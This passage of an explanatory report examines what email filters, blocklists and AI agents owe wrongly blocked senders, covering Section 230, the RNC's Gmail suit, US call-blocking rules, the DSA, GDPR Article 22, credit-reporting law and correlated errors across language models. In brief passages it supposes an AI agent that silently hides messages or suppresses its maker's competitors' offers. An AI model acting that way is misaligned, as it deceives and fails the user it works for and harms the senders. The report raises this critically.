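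In 2024 Ethan Zuckerman, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts, asked a court to declare that part (B) protected a program he planned to build, which would let Facebook users empty their news feeds by unfollowing everyone. The judge dismissed the case as premature because the program didn't exist yet, so his reading of part (B), which would help makers of such tools, remains untested.

Section 230 may not protect what an AI writes. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content when it generates new text, and that Section 230 would not protect the result. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said they don't think it covers AI-generated text.

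Both sides could be right about the same agent. If the agent leaves the plumber's quote out of a summary, it has restricted access to the quote, and the immunity seems to apply. If it tells the customer "this plumber is a known scammer", the plumber would be suing over the agent's own statement, and the immunity seems much less likely to apply. A maker worried about lawsuits might therefore have a perverse incentive to let its agent hide messages and say nothing.

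Part (A) is also hard to apply to inferred preferences, because it protects the blocking of material that the provider or user "considers" objectionable. If an agent blocks a plumber's quote because it guesses that its user dislikes emails from tradespeople, it isn't clear that either the provider or the user has considered the quote. Under *Enigma*, a maker that had its agent hide a rival company's offers would be taking a real risk.

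### Republican email and Gmail

The largest dispute over a mailbox provider's filter began with an experiment reported in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020* (2022). Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University created 102 accounts at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, signed them up for mail from presidential, Senate and House candidates, and collected more than 318,000 emails between July and November 2020.

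Gmail marked about 68% of the Republican campaign emails as spam and 8% of the Democratic ones, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*. Outlook and Yahoo marked a larger share of the Democratic emails as spam, by about 20 and 14 percentage points respectively.

A gap of 60 points is far too large to be chance. The researchers also compared emails with similar features, and differences remained. But they could see only what the filters did, not why, and they didn't know how often real Gmail users had reported each campaign's mail as spam, which is one of the main things Gmail's filter learns from. Their test accounts were also new and had no history, unlike most people's. When the researchers marked messages as spam or not spam in some accounts, Gmail adapted, and Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, said its bias then almost disappeared.

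Republican committees nonetheless took the study to the Federal Election Commission in April 2022, arguing that Google was in effect making an illegal donation to the Democrats. While the complaint was pending, the commission let Google run a trial in which mail from registered campaigns skipped the spam filter and users could choose to stop receiving it. The Republican National Committee (RNC) didn't join the trial. The commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023, after finding that Google had commercial reasons for its filtering.

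The RNC sued instead, in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections. *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?* (Colvin and Liedtke, 2022) reports that Google denied suppressing the party's mail. The RNC's claim was more specific than the study. It alleged that Gmail had sent its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022, and that this stopped once the RNC sued, even though the RNC then sent more email. It also said it had been emailing people who had recently engaged with its mail, and that its spam rate was within Google's suggested limits.

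That pattern deserved an explanation, and it could have an innocent one. For example, a surge of fundraising emails near the end of each month may have drawn more complaints. But the case ended before Google had to produce the evidence that could have settled the question.

Judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the RNC's suit in 2023, partly under Section 230. After the RNC added new allegations, he rejected that defence but dismissed the suit again in 2024 because the claims themselves failed. *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that he was wrong about Section 230. It also points out that the study's researchers criticised how the RNC read their results.

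On 16 January 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal without ruling on Section 230. The main obstacle for the RNC in the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) was that it wasn't a Gmail user:

- The RNC argued that Google was a common carrier, like a railway, and had to carry its messages. The court found email an imperfect fit for this law, and added that filtering is a service Google provides to its users, not to people who write to them.
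- California's civil rights law protects people who deal with a business or intend to. The RNC had done neither.
- For negligence, the RNC needed a special relationship with Google. The court accepted that harm to the RNC was arguably foreseeable, but thought that a duty of care towards senders could deter useful spam filtering.
- The RNC couldn't get an injunction, because by its own account the problem had stopped.

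The ruling isn't a binding precedent, but its reasoning would also apply to an AI agent. The plumber has no contract with the company that makes the customer's agent and has probably never visited its website. The think tank TechFreedom had urged this result, arguing that courts aren't equipped to second-guess filters that constantly change and work on probabilities. That is a reasonable argument against having judges decide which messages are spam, but it is less convincing against asking a company to explain a pattern as odd as the one the RNC alleged.

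Regulators may have an easier route because they can act for users. In August 2025, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet, about reports that Gmail was blocking Republican messages but letting through similar Democratic ones. He warned that keeping people from receiving messages they expected, or from donating as they wished, could break the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Google replied that its filters use objective signals, such as how often people mark a sender's mail as spam, and apply them regardless of politics.

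Ferguson's letter relied on press reports and isn't a finding that Google did anything wrong. It also came from an official whose own party had complained, which is a reason to want an independent test. But the letter is right to focus on users. If Gmail hides mail that its users have asked for, it is failing its own customers, who, unlike the RNC, have a relationship with the company.

### What the suits corrected

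Senders got most of their practical results before any judgment. AOL and Hotmail let Harris' mail through, and MAPS delisted Media3 about 14 months after listing it. Spamhaus left its entries on Ames and McGee up despite several emails from McGee, but removed them 16 days after their solicitors wrote. Spamhaus attributed the removal to a policy of deleting entries after six months, which Warby found questionable because the entries weren't yet six months old. The threat of a lawsuit seems to get a listing reviewed, but it works as well for a spammer with a good lawyer as for an innocent sender.

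These cases are also a poor guide to how often lists are wrong. Nearly all the senders who sued were political campaigns or businesses in bulk email, marketing or hosting, because they had enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit. They are also the senders most likely to have given someone reason to complain. A small business that shares an address with a spammer would be a much more sympathetic plaintiff, but such businesses almost never sue.

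The delay alone would rule out a lawsuit for most people. The e360 case took five years, and the company had closed by the time it won $3. The RNC waited more than three years to learn that it had no claim. If the plumber loses a $400 job to a false listing, the loss is easy to prove but much too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

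## Which laws require notice and redress when messages are blocked?

A right to contest a block only helps someone like the plumber if they can use it without a lawyer. Some laws create rights like this. US phone companies that block suspected scam calls have to signal the block to the caller, and US credit agencies have to investigate entries that people dispute. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove posts, and it limits fully automated decisions about people. Legislators didn't write any of these laws for email filters, and the laws mostly don't cover the plumber's quote.

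### Blocked phone calls in the United States

The TRACED Act of 2019 requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, to make sure that legitimate callers get "transparency and effective redress" when analytics software blocks their calls. Phone companies use this software, which looks for suspicious calling patterns, to block many spam and fraud calls. The average American gets 13 of these calls a month, according to an industry estimate the FCC cites in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025).

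The detailed rules are in *Delivery restrictions*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). They mainly bind the terminating provider, the phone company that serves the person receiving the call:

- If it blocks a call because of analytics, it must immediately send a code back to where the call started. Every phone company along the route must pass the code on.
- Its public website must give a single contact point for complaints about wrongful blocks. It can't charge for complaints made in good faith.
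- If a caller makes a credible complaint and the company agrees that the block was wrong, it must promptly stop blocking the number.
- If customers can opt in or out of the blocking, they can ask for a free list of the calls to their number that the company blocked in the previous 28 days. The company has three business days to provide it.

The list of blocked calls is unusual because it helps the person waiting for the call. A customer expecting a plumber's call could find it on the list, but would have to think to ask for the list.

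Under separate rules for emergency calls, phone companies may not block calls to 911 and must make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centres and government emergency numbers. Preventing these blocks makes sense because a later complaint would not help someone who needed an ambulance.

It's less clear how quickly a company has to deal with an ordinary complaint. The FCC's regulation applies a 24-hour deadline to disputes about caller ID authentication, which checks whether a call really comes from the number it displays. It sets no deadline for investigating complaints about other wrongful blocks. However, the FCC describes its rules as requiring a status update on blocking disputes within 24 hours.

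#### The signalling codes

Phone calls over the internet use the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which has three-digit codes for calls that fail. The FCC took more than four years to settle on a code for blocked calls. In 2020 it chose codes 607 and 608. According to TransNexus' *Will call blocking notification happen on January 1?*, 607 means that the person called doesn't want the call, and 608 means that someone along the route rejected it before it reached them. A caller who gets a 607 has nothing to appeal, but a 608 may be a mistake.

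After a trade group for phone companies objected, the FCC temporarily allowed code 603 as well. This older code just means "Decline", so a caller couldn't tell whether software had blocked the call or a person had rejected it.

Since 25 March 2026, the FCC has required 603+, a new version of code 603. It carries the text "Network Blocked" and must include a notice that analytics caused the block, along with contact details for disputing it. Code 608 could carry similar details, but only in an optional attachment that phone companies had found difficult to implement.

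The details matter because finding the right company used to be most of the work of disputing a block. TCN, which makes software for call centres, told the FCC that it took 10 to 20 hours to diagnose one wrongful block and open a complaint. TCN was arguing for a different code, so it had some reason to stress the difficulty, but even two hours would be too much for a plumber trying to return one call. The new code should remove most of this work. It has been compulsory for less than a year, so it's probably too early to tell how often complaints succeed.

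Some callers still won't get the details. Older phone networks use a different system, which can turn a 603+ code into a plain 603. Callers also need equipment that can read the new text. The FCC expects businesses that make many calls to upgrade, but the plumber's mobile phone may just show that the call failed.

Phone companies don't have to notify callers when they block numbers on a do-not-originate list. These lists cover numbers that nobody should be calling from, such as invalid or unused ones, so they work much like Spamhaus' Policy Blocklist. But unused numbers eventually go to new customers, and the FCC acknowledges that some companies can't update their lists in real time. A company with an outdated list could block a new customer's number without telling anyone.

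The rules for text messages are weaker than those for calls. Mobile companies must provide a contact point for senders who can document that their texts were blocked, but nobody has to notify senders of a block, because the duty to send a code covers only calls.

#### Call screening on the handset

On some phones, an assistant answers unknown callers, asks why they are calling and can hang up on suspected spam. The FCC's rules probably don't cover this, because they apply to phone companies, and to outside blocking services only when a phone company uses them. An assistant that comes with the phone, or an app that the customer installs, works for the customer rather than the phone company. If a phone company ran the same assistant in its network and blocked calls based on the assistant's analysis, the company would probably have to send the code that signals a blocked call.

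Notice depends on where the software runs, even though the plumber loses the call either way. One reason for the difference is that customers choose their own apps and can usually change the settings, while a phone company can block calls it considers very likely illegal without letting customers opt out.

In 2020, the FCC also declined to require redress for labels such as "Scam Likely", which let the phone ring but make people less likely to answer. An AI agent that puts a plumber's quote at the bottom of a summary has a similar effect, because the quote is delivered but the recipient is less likely to notice it.

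Under the FCC's rules, a phone company that blocks calls without an opt-out is protected from liability only if it has human oversight, stops blocking as soon as it knows the calls are probably lawful, and provides the notice and complaints process. This seems fairer than Section 230(c)(2), which protects email filters without requiring any redress.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives people who post online a fuller procedure than callers get in the United States. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information for their users. If a service removes or demotes a user's post because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, the service must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must set out the facts and the rule, explain any use of automation, and tell the user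 how to object. It should reach the user by the time the restriction starts.

Online platforms, which also distribute their users' posts to the public, have further duties unless they are small companies. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide and can charge the user no more than a nominal fee. Its decisions don't bind the platform, but they give users an outside review, which the guidelines for blocklist operators don't include.

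Private email doesn't get these further protections. According to the DSA's introduction, email and private messaging services aren't online platforms, because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. A public channel on a messaging app can count as a platform, since anyone may join it. The plumber may therefore be able to go to a dispute body if the app removes an advert posted in a public channel, but has no such route if an email provider hides a quote.

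The duty to give reasons might still apply to a mailbox provider, because storing people's mail can count as hosting. But the provider owes reasons only to users of its own service. A plumber who emails a Gmail user from another provider probably doesn't count as a user of Gmail. The Republican National Committee had much the same problem in California. A plumber who also uses Gmail would have a better argument.

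Article 17 also makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers a lot of spam. The exception is sensible, because services would otherwise have to write to spammers about every message they blocked. But a provider that mistakes the plumber's quote for part of a spam campaign will also conclude that it doesn't have to give reasons. Senders wrongly blocked as spammers are therefore among the least likely to get an explanation, even though they need one most.

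An AI agent that filters for one user is even further from what the DSA covers. Article 17 applies when a service decides that content is illegal or breaks its terms. An agent that hides a quote because its user dislikes advertising has made neither decision.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses the problem through rules on the sender's personal data. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, Article 22 applies when a decision about an individual is made solely by automated processing and has legal effects or significantly affects that person.

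Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Anyone who relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given someone a poor score, and a lender refused them a loan. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost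 all cases.

The law firm Bird & Bird explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, SCHUFA, must now comply with Article 22, not just the lender. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation from either, since SCHUFA would deny making the decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

SCHUFA's argument is close to Lewis and Sergeant's view that blocklist operators only publish an opinion. The plumber can face the same problem, because the administrator of the customer's server usually doesn't know why Spamhaus listed the plumber, and Spamhaus can truthfully reply that it didn't refuse the quote. The court's approach seems better because it puts the duty on whoever knows the reasons.

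#### How much explanation the person gets

In a later case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the credit agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may help to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

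An explanation like this could help a blocked sender decide what to do next. For example, a mailbox provider might tell the plumber, "Your domain is two weeks old. If it were three months old, we would have delivered your message." The plumber would then know that waiting might work and that changing the text of the quote probably wouldn't.

The ruling also requires a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. This could work well for spam traps, because an independent reviewer could check the evidence behind a listing without showing the sender which addresses are traps.

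#### Would this cover domain reputation?

A domain reputation resembles a credit score, but a blocked sender would have trouble meeting all the conditions of Article 22.

The GDPR protects only natural persons, not companies. A plumber who trades under their own name and domain could be covered, but one who sends the same quotes through a limited company probably wouldn't be. A shared mail server's reputation is even harder to treat as a judgement about any one of its customers.

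Heavy reliance would be easier to show, at least for blocklists, because many servers refuse mail at the first match. The argument is weaker if a provider's filter treats a listing as one of many signals.

The effect on the sender is probably the biggest obstacle. Losing a job offer because of a blocked email would be serious, but losing one quote may not be. The Austrian case involved only €10 a month, which suggests the sums don't have to be large, although the CJEU wasn't asked about the size of the effect.

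If the plumber won this argument, the filter's owner would need a law authorising its automated decisions, because the plumber has no contract with the owner and hasn't consented to filtering. Without such a law, some ordinary spam filtering would be illegal. Courts will probably want to avoid that result, and the easiest way is to hold that a blocked email doesn't affect the sender significantly enough.

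Article 22 is unlikely to apply to an AI agent's user, because the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities. The agent's maker could still have duties under the GDPR, since it handles senders' personal data. But if the agent hides a plumber's quote from one customer, the effect on the plumber is small. If many agents relied on a shared score for the plumber, the situation would be much more like the SCHUFA case.

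Even a successful request might come too late, because companies normally have one month to answer requests under the GDPR and can take two more months if a request is complex.

#### Proposed amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

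The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, has moved back towards the existing rule. Its April negotiating note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use by letting a company automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. Neither change would make much difference to the plumber, who has no contract with the filter's owner.

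A dispute over the definition of personal data could matter more. The Commission wanted to clarify that information isn't personal data for a company that can't reasonably identify the person it relates to. A list operator that knows only a server's address might then have argued that the GDPR didn't apply. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition.

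None of this is law yet. The EU institutions can't start negotiating until the European Parliament settles its own position, and the camps there were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

### Credit reports in the United States

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers a system that works much like a blocklist. An agency collects reports about people from many companies, and lenders use its files to decide whom to refuse. The act gives people a way to correct those files without going to court.

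A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied it. The person then has 60 days to ask for a free copy of the report. The lender's notice is similar to a bounce message that names the blocklist and links to the listing, except that the lender must send it.

If the person disputes an entry, the agency must investigate for free. It has five business days to pass the dispute to the company that supplied the information, and normally 30 days to finish. It can take up to 15 more days if the person sends more information during that time. It can dismiss a frivolous dispute, but must explain why.

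The agency must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or incomplete, or can't verify. If it later restores a deleted entry, it must tell the person within five business days. A rule like this would have helped the Plusnet customers whose addresses went back on a Spamhaus list without warning. Most negative entries must also come off after seven years.

Requiring an agency to delete entries it can't verify especially helps innocent people, because they don't have to prove that something never happened. The same rule would be riskier for a blocklist, because spammers could dispute every listing and hope the operator couldn't confirm some of them in time.

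The right's usefulness depends on how carefully the agency investigates. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), someone had opened credit cards in Jennifer Cushman's name. When she complained, the agency just asked the card companies to confirm their records. A federal appeals court held that an agency may have to do more if it has reason to doubt its source. Blocklist operators could easily make the same mistake by checking a listing only against the spam trap's own log.

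Some evidence suggests that disputes work. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with expert help. One in five had an error that a credit reporting agency corrected after they disputed it, and about four in five of those who filed disputes got some change. People without help might do worse. The results also suggest that many errors remain until someone looks for them, even in a system that has been regulated for decades.

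The act almost certainly doesn't cover blocklists. It covers reports about a person's "general reputation" only if they help to decide whether that person gets credit, insurance, a job or something similar, and spam filtering isn't one of those uses. An AI agent that sorts one user's mail isn't a credit agency either, because it doesn't supply reports to anyone else. The act could become relevant if an employer's agent used a score from an outside company to decide which job applicants' emails to show.

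### How the laws compare

| Law | Who has duties | What triggers them | What the affected person gets | How fast | Does it reach an agent filtering for one user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US call-blocking rules | The phone company serving the person called | Blocking a call because of analytics | A code with contact details and a free complaint; customers can often get a list of blocked calls | Code immediately; list in three business days; no clear deadline for complaints | Only for calls, and only if a phone company provides the agent |
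| Digital Services Act | Hosting services, with extra duties for larger platforms | Restricting a user's content as illegal or against the terms | Reasons; on platforms, also a complaint and an outside dispute body | Reasons when the restriction starts; the outside body normally has 90 days | Probably not |
| GDPR Article 22 | Whoever makes the automated decision, including a score that others rely on heavily | A legal or similarly significant effect on an individual | An explanation, and usually human review | Normally one month | Rarely, unless many agents share a score |
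| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Credit agencies, their sources and lenders | A refusal based on a report, or a dispute | The agency's name, a copy of the report and a free investigation | Normally 30 days | No |

If the plumber phones a customer and the phone company's analytics block the call, the company must immediately send back a code and accept a complaint free of charge. But if the plumber emails the same customer a quote and a filter hides it, none of these laws clearly requires anyone to tell the plumber, even if the quote was worth far more than the call.

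Customers can often get a list of the calls that their phone company blocked, but none of these laws gives them a similar right to a list of the emails that their AI agent left out.

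## What does a private filter owe the people it blocks?

The law lets most private filters block an email without telling the sender why, so what they owe senders is mostly a moral question. One argument is that they owe senders nothing, because nobody has to read a message they don't want.

### The user's right to refuse

The best-known legal support for that answer is a case about paper mail. Complaints to the US Postmaster General about lewd advertising rose from 50,000 to 250,000 a year, and in 1967 Congress responded with a law that let householders stop all further mail from a sender whose advertising they found sexually provocative. Publishers and mail-order businesses sued, arguing that the law violated their rights to free speech and due process.

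In *Rowan v. U. S. Post Office Dept* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the mailers. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a mailer's right to communicate "must stop at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee." The householder didn't have to justify the choice, and could even use the law to stop a catalogue of fabrics. Burger made the choice final because an official who reviewed it would have to judge the content of the mail, which would look a lot like censorship. Similarly, if a reviewer could decide that an email customer ought to have wanted a plumber's advertisement, the reviewer would be choosing what the customer reads.

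But the senders in *Rowan* did get a procedure. The Post Office first sent them an order to stop. If it believed a sender had ignored the order, it had to give its reasons, allow 15 days for a reply and offer a hearing. The sender could argue that the original mailing wasn't an advertisement, or that it had sent nothing since, but it couldn't challenge the householder's judgment of the mailing. A court then had to hold a second hearing before it could order the sender to comply.

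That division seems right for email too, although the senders in *Rowan* risked punishment for contempt of court, while a plumber whose email is blocked loses only a reader. Householders have always been free to throw away a letter without giving the sender a hearing.

The ruling also depended on "an affirmative act of the addressee", meaning that the householder had told the Post Office to stop the mail. A customer who tells an agent to hide everything from a particular plumber has done much the same. It's harder to find such an act when the agent infers from a few ignored emails that the customer dislikes hearing from tradespeople. The customer chose the agent and so gave it some judgement, as people do when they ask an assistant to open their post. But if the assistant throws away a quote that the customer requested, the customer hasn't refused it.

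A user can also choose to accept mistakes. Someone with 300 unread emails might tell an agent, "Hide anything that looks like a sales pitch, even if I miss a few things." That's reasonable, and a plumber whose quote gets hidden as a result has little to complain about. But few users could say how many messages they would miss, so it's doubtful that most have really made this choice.

Refusing mail for someone else needs more justification than refusing your own. The 1967 law let parents include their children under 19 in an order. Justice Brennan agreed with the result in *Rowan* but pointed out that parents might use this power to keep political or religious mail from an 18-year-old. An employer or relative who sets the rules for another person's agent could block the same kinds of messages.

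Mailbox providers also refuse mail on other people's behalf. Cyber Promotions was sending millions of advertisements a day to members of AOL, then the largest online service in the United States, and many of them had complained that they couldn't get off Cyber's lists. In *Cyber Promotions, Inc. v. American Online, Inc* (1996), Judge Weiner of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania held that AOL could block the mail, because the constitutional right to free speech didn't entitle Cyber to reach a private company's members.

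Cyber had argued that only AOL could deliver email to AOL's members. Weiner replied that Cyber could still advertise to them by post, phone, television or website, and could email the members of competing services such as CompuServe and Prodigy. AOL had about six million subscribers, roughly half the total for the major online services. These alternatives were enough for an advertiser, who can look for other customers. They would help the plumber less, because the quote is for one particular customer.

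The right to refuse messages protects a user who has actually refused them and an agent that carries out that refusal, but not an agent that hides something the user wanted.

### Lessig, Post and the "vigilantes"

The people who run shared blocklists can't justify a block by pointing to one user's refusal of mail, because they make judgements for thousands of servers. The law professor Lawrence Lessig called them "vigilantes" in the Industry Standard's *The Spam Wars* (1998). He didn't think a private boycott should settle "fundamental policy questions about how the Net will work", and wanted a process in which people could disagree without punishment. He admitted that no such process existed online and that he didn't know what could replace the boycott.

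Lessig returned to the subject in *A Bounty on Spammers* (eWeek, 2002). His examples included SPEWS, a blocklist whose website gave "One does not" as the answer to how to contact it. He accepted that the people behind such lists meant well, but objected that software imposed the punishment before any person had judged the case, and that some of the accused would be innocent.

Lessig's alternative was a law requiring advertisers to put a label in the subject line, with a $10,000 reward for the first person to track down each spammer who didn't. Users could then filter labelled advertising or keep it. But the law would do nothing about spammers nobody could find, and people can't judge every block in advance. Lessig's argument for appeals was stronger, because an appeal can come after the block.

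David Post, another law professor, defended the blocklists in *What Larry Doesn't Get* (2000). He thought people could just as easily call the vigilantes "activists", and that a boycott which network operators freely join is a reasonable way to make rules. He compared it to the English language, whose grammar and vocabulary shape how people live together. They develop through millions of separate choices, and nobody wants a government ministry to plan them. Post agreed with Lessig that concentrated power is dangerous, but didn't think Lessig had shown that a free market would produce it.

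The comparison with English fits the people who choose a filter better than the people it blocks. The plumber can't opt out of the blocklist on a customer's server the way someone can avoid using a new word they dislike.

Post and Paul Vixie, who created the first blocklist, had discussed this with a Harvard class in 1999. *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*, a student's notes from the class, records Post's argument that providers don't impose blocklists on anyone, because customers choose their provider. MIT's network manager objected that people in Cambridge who wanted broadband could get it from only one company. Jonathan Zittrain, arguing Lessig's side, doubted that customers knew enough about the lists to choose well, and Post answered that voters are badly informed too.

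Vixie conceded that, viewed objectively, his project sounded pretty bad, since one person could cut off a large part of the internet without accountability. He had expected someone to sue him quickly so that a court would set the rules. MIT's manager said another list had blocked the university. MIT got off the list fairly quickly, partly because some companies exempted it but kept blocking everyone else listed. A small business would be unlikely to get such an exemption.

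Post said he would worry more if there were only one list, or if Microsoft built one into its software. For email, that worry now seems justified, because Spamhaus dominates blocklist use. Spamhaus may well have earned its position by being better than its rivals, but Post's defence depends on people having real alternatives. When nearly all of them choose the same list, a mistake on it affects a sender much as a bad law would. The operator of such a list therefore has a stronger duty to explain and correct its listings than someone who keeps a private list for one server.

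Every user can give an AI agent different instructions. This could bring email closer to the world Post wanted, but only if the agents also reach different decisions.

### What the agent owes its user

A user who loses wanted mail has a simpler claim than the sender, because the agent is supposed to work for the user. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, contrasts social media feeds, which he says companies train to addict people, with a loyal agent that filters the feed as its user prefers. Boulos works for Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents, so he has an interest in people trusting agents. He is mainly concerned with platforms that shut agents out, but the idea of loyalty applies equally well to email. If a customer wants a plumber's quote and the agent hides it, it has let down both of them.

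An agent can identify messages accurately and still be disloyal to its user, for example by hiding offers from its maker's competitors. An agent that honestly mistakes a quote for advertising is loyal but inaccurate. More testing would help with the inaccurate agent, but the disloyal one may already be doing what its maker wants.

Human agents, such as lawyers and estate agents, owe their clients loyalty and care. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, adds a duty to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the agent knows the client would want. An estate agent who forgot to mention an offer on a house would breach this duty. Software isn't an agent in this legal sense, so the comparison doesn't by itself create a legal duty, but it is a good guide to what people reasonably expect when a company sells them an agent to handle their messages.

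This approach also fits well with the right to refuse, because the user still decides what to read and doesn't have to justify anything to strangers. But the user usually doesn't know a message is missing, and the sender may be the only person who does. An agent that ignores every objection from senders discards some of the best evidence of its own mistakes. It would have a reason to listen to the plumber for the customer's sake, even if it owed the plumber nothing.

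Protecting the user's interests doesn't fully protect the sender's, though. A customer who asked five plumbers for quotes may not care much if one quote goes missing, because four are enough. But the plumber who sent it has lost a chance at a $400 job and may have spent an hour preparing the quote. The customer asked for that work, so it seems fair to expect the customer to make a reasonable effort to receive it. The customer doesn't owe that effort to a stranger who sends an unsolicited advertisement.

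A sender also has a claim of their own not to be falsely called a scammer, whether or not the customer wanted the message.

### When many agents make the same mistake

A single wrongful block usually does little harm, since a plumber whose message is blocked can find another customer. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022) that an arbitrary decision isn't normally a moral problem in itself, but can become one at scale. An applicant turned down by one employer for a silly reason can apply elsewhere. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, that reason can shut the applicant out of a whole range of jobs.

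This can happen even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose agents wrongly hide one requested quote in 100, and 100 plumbers each send quotes to ten customers. The agents will hide about ten of the 1,000 quotes. If they make their mistakes independently, about ten plumbers will lose one quote each, and most of them will barely notice. If the agents all judge a given plumber the same way, one plumber will lose all ten. Sending more quotes won't help that plumber, because the next agent will make the same mistake.

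A shared reputation feed can have this effect even if every agent uses a different model, because they all start from the same bad score.

Users may create this situation by making sensible individual choices. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021) that two firms can each do best by adopting the same accurate algorithm, but both hire worse people than if they had used less accurate, independent judges. With independent judges, one firm can spot a good candidate whom the other missed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the cause as correlated failures. Similarly, customers might all pick the best-rated agent. If it wrongly blocked the plumber, none of them would see the plumber's messages and notice the mistake.

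#### What happened in hiring

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics's algorithms recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers usually rejected those applicants without further review.

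Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. If the decisions had been independent, fewer than 0.1% would have. Applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the figure that low. But the results of an older experiment, which sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

Some of the pymetrics rejections came from one model that several companies shared, but different models also rejected the same people, probably in part because they used the same evidence. Pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. A bad verdict in a shared reputation feed could similarly lead many filters to block the same sender. However, the study didn't test whether the games predict who will do a job well, so some of the people every model rejected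 may have been poor candidates.

#### How often language models fail together

Using different language models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern continues, agents will make fewer mistakes as models improve, but a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes will be shared.

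The researchers also had 20 models rank résumés in a simulated job market where each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Independent random choices would have left out only about 0.3%. Here too, some résumés were probably a poor fit for the job.

More recent measurements point the same way:

- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 companies. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of queries in one comparison, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model that already allowed for shared errors.
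- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent judges would have produced less than one such case.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
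- Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to read truth judgements from models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted hardly moved, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier it rose slightly.

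None of these studies tested email filters, and some of the numbers don't apply to them. An agent's basic choice is to show a message or hide it, so two agents that are both wrong about a message must have made the same choice. The 60% and 87% figures describe which wrong answer the models chose, so they have no equivalent here. The more important number for the plumber is how often two agents are wrong about the same message, which is closer to what the nine-judge study and Gorbett and colleagues measured.

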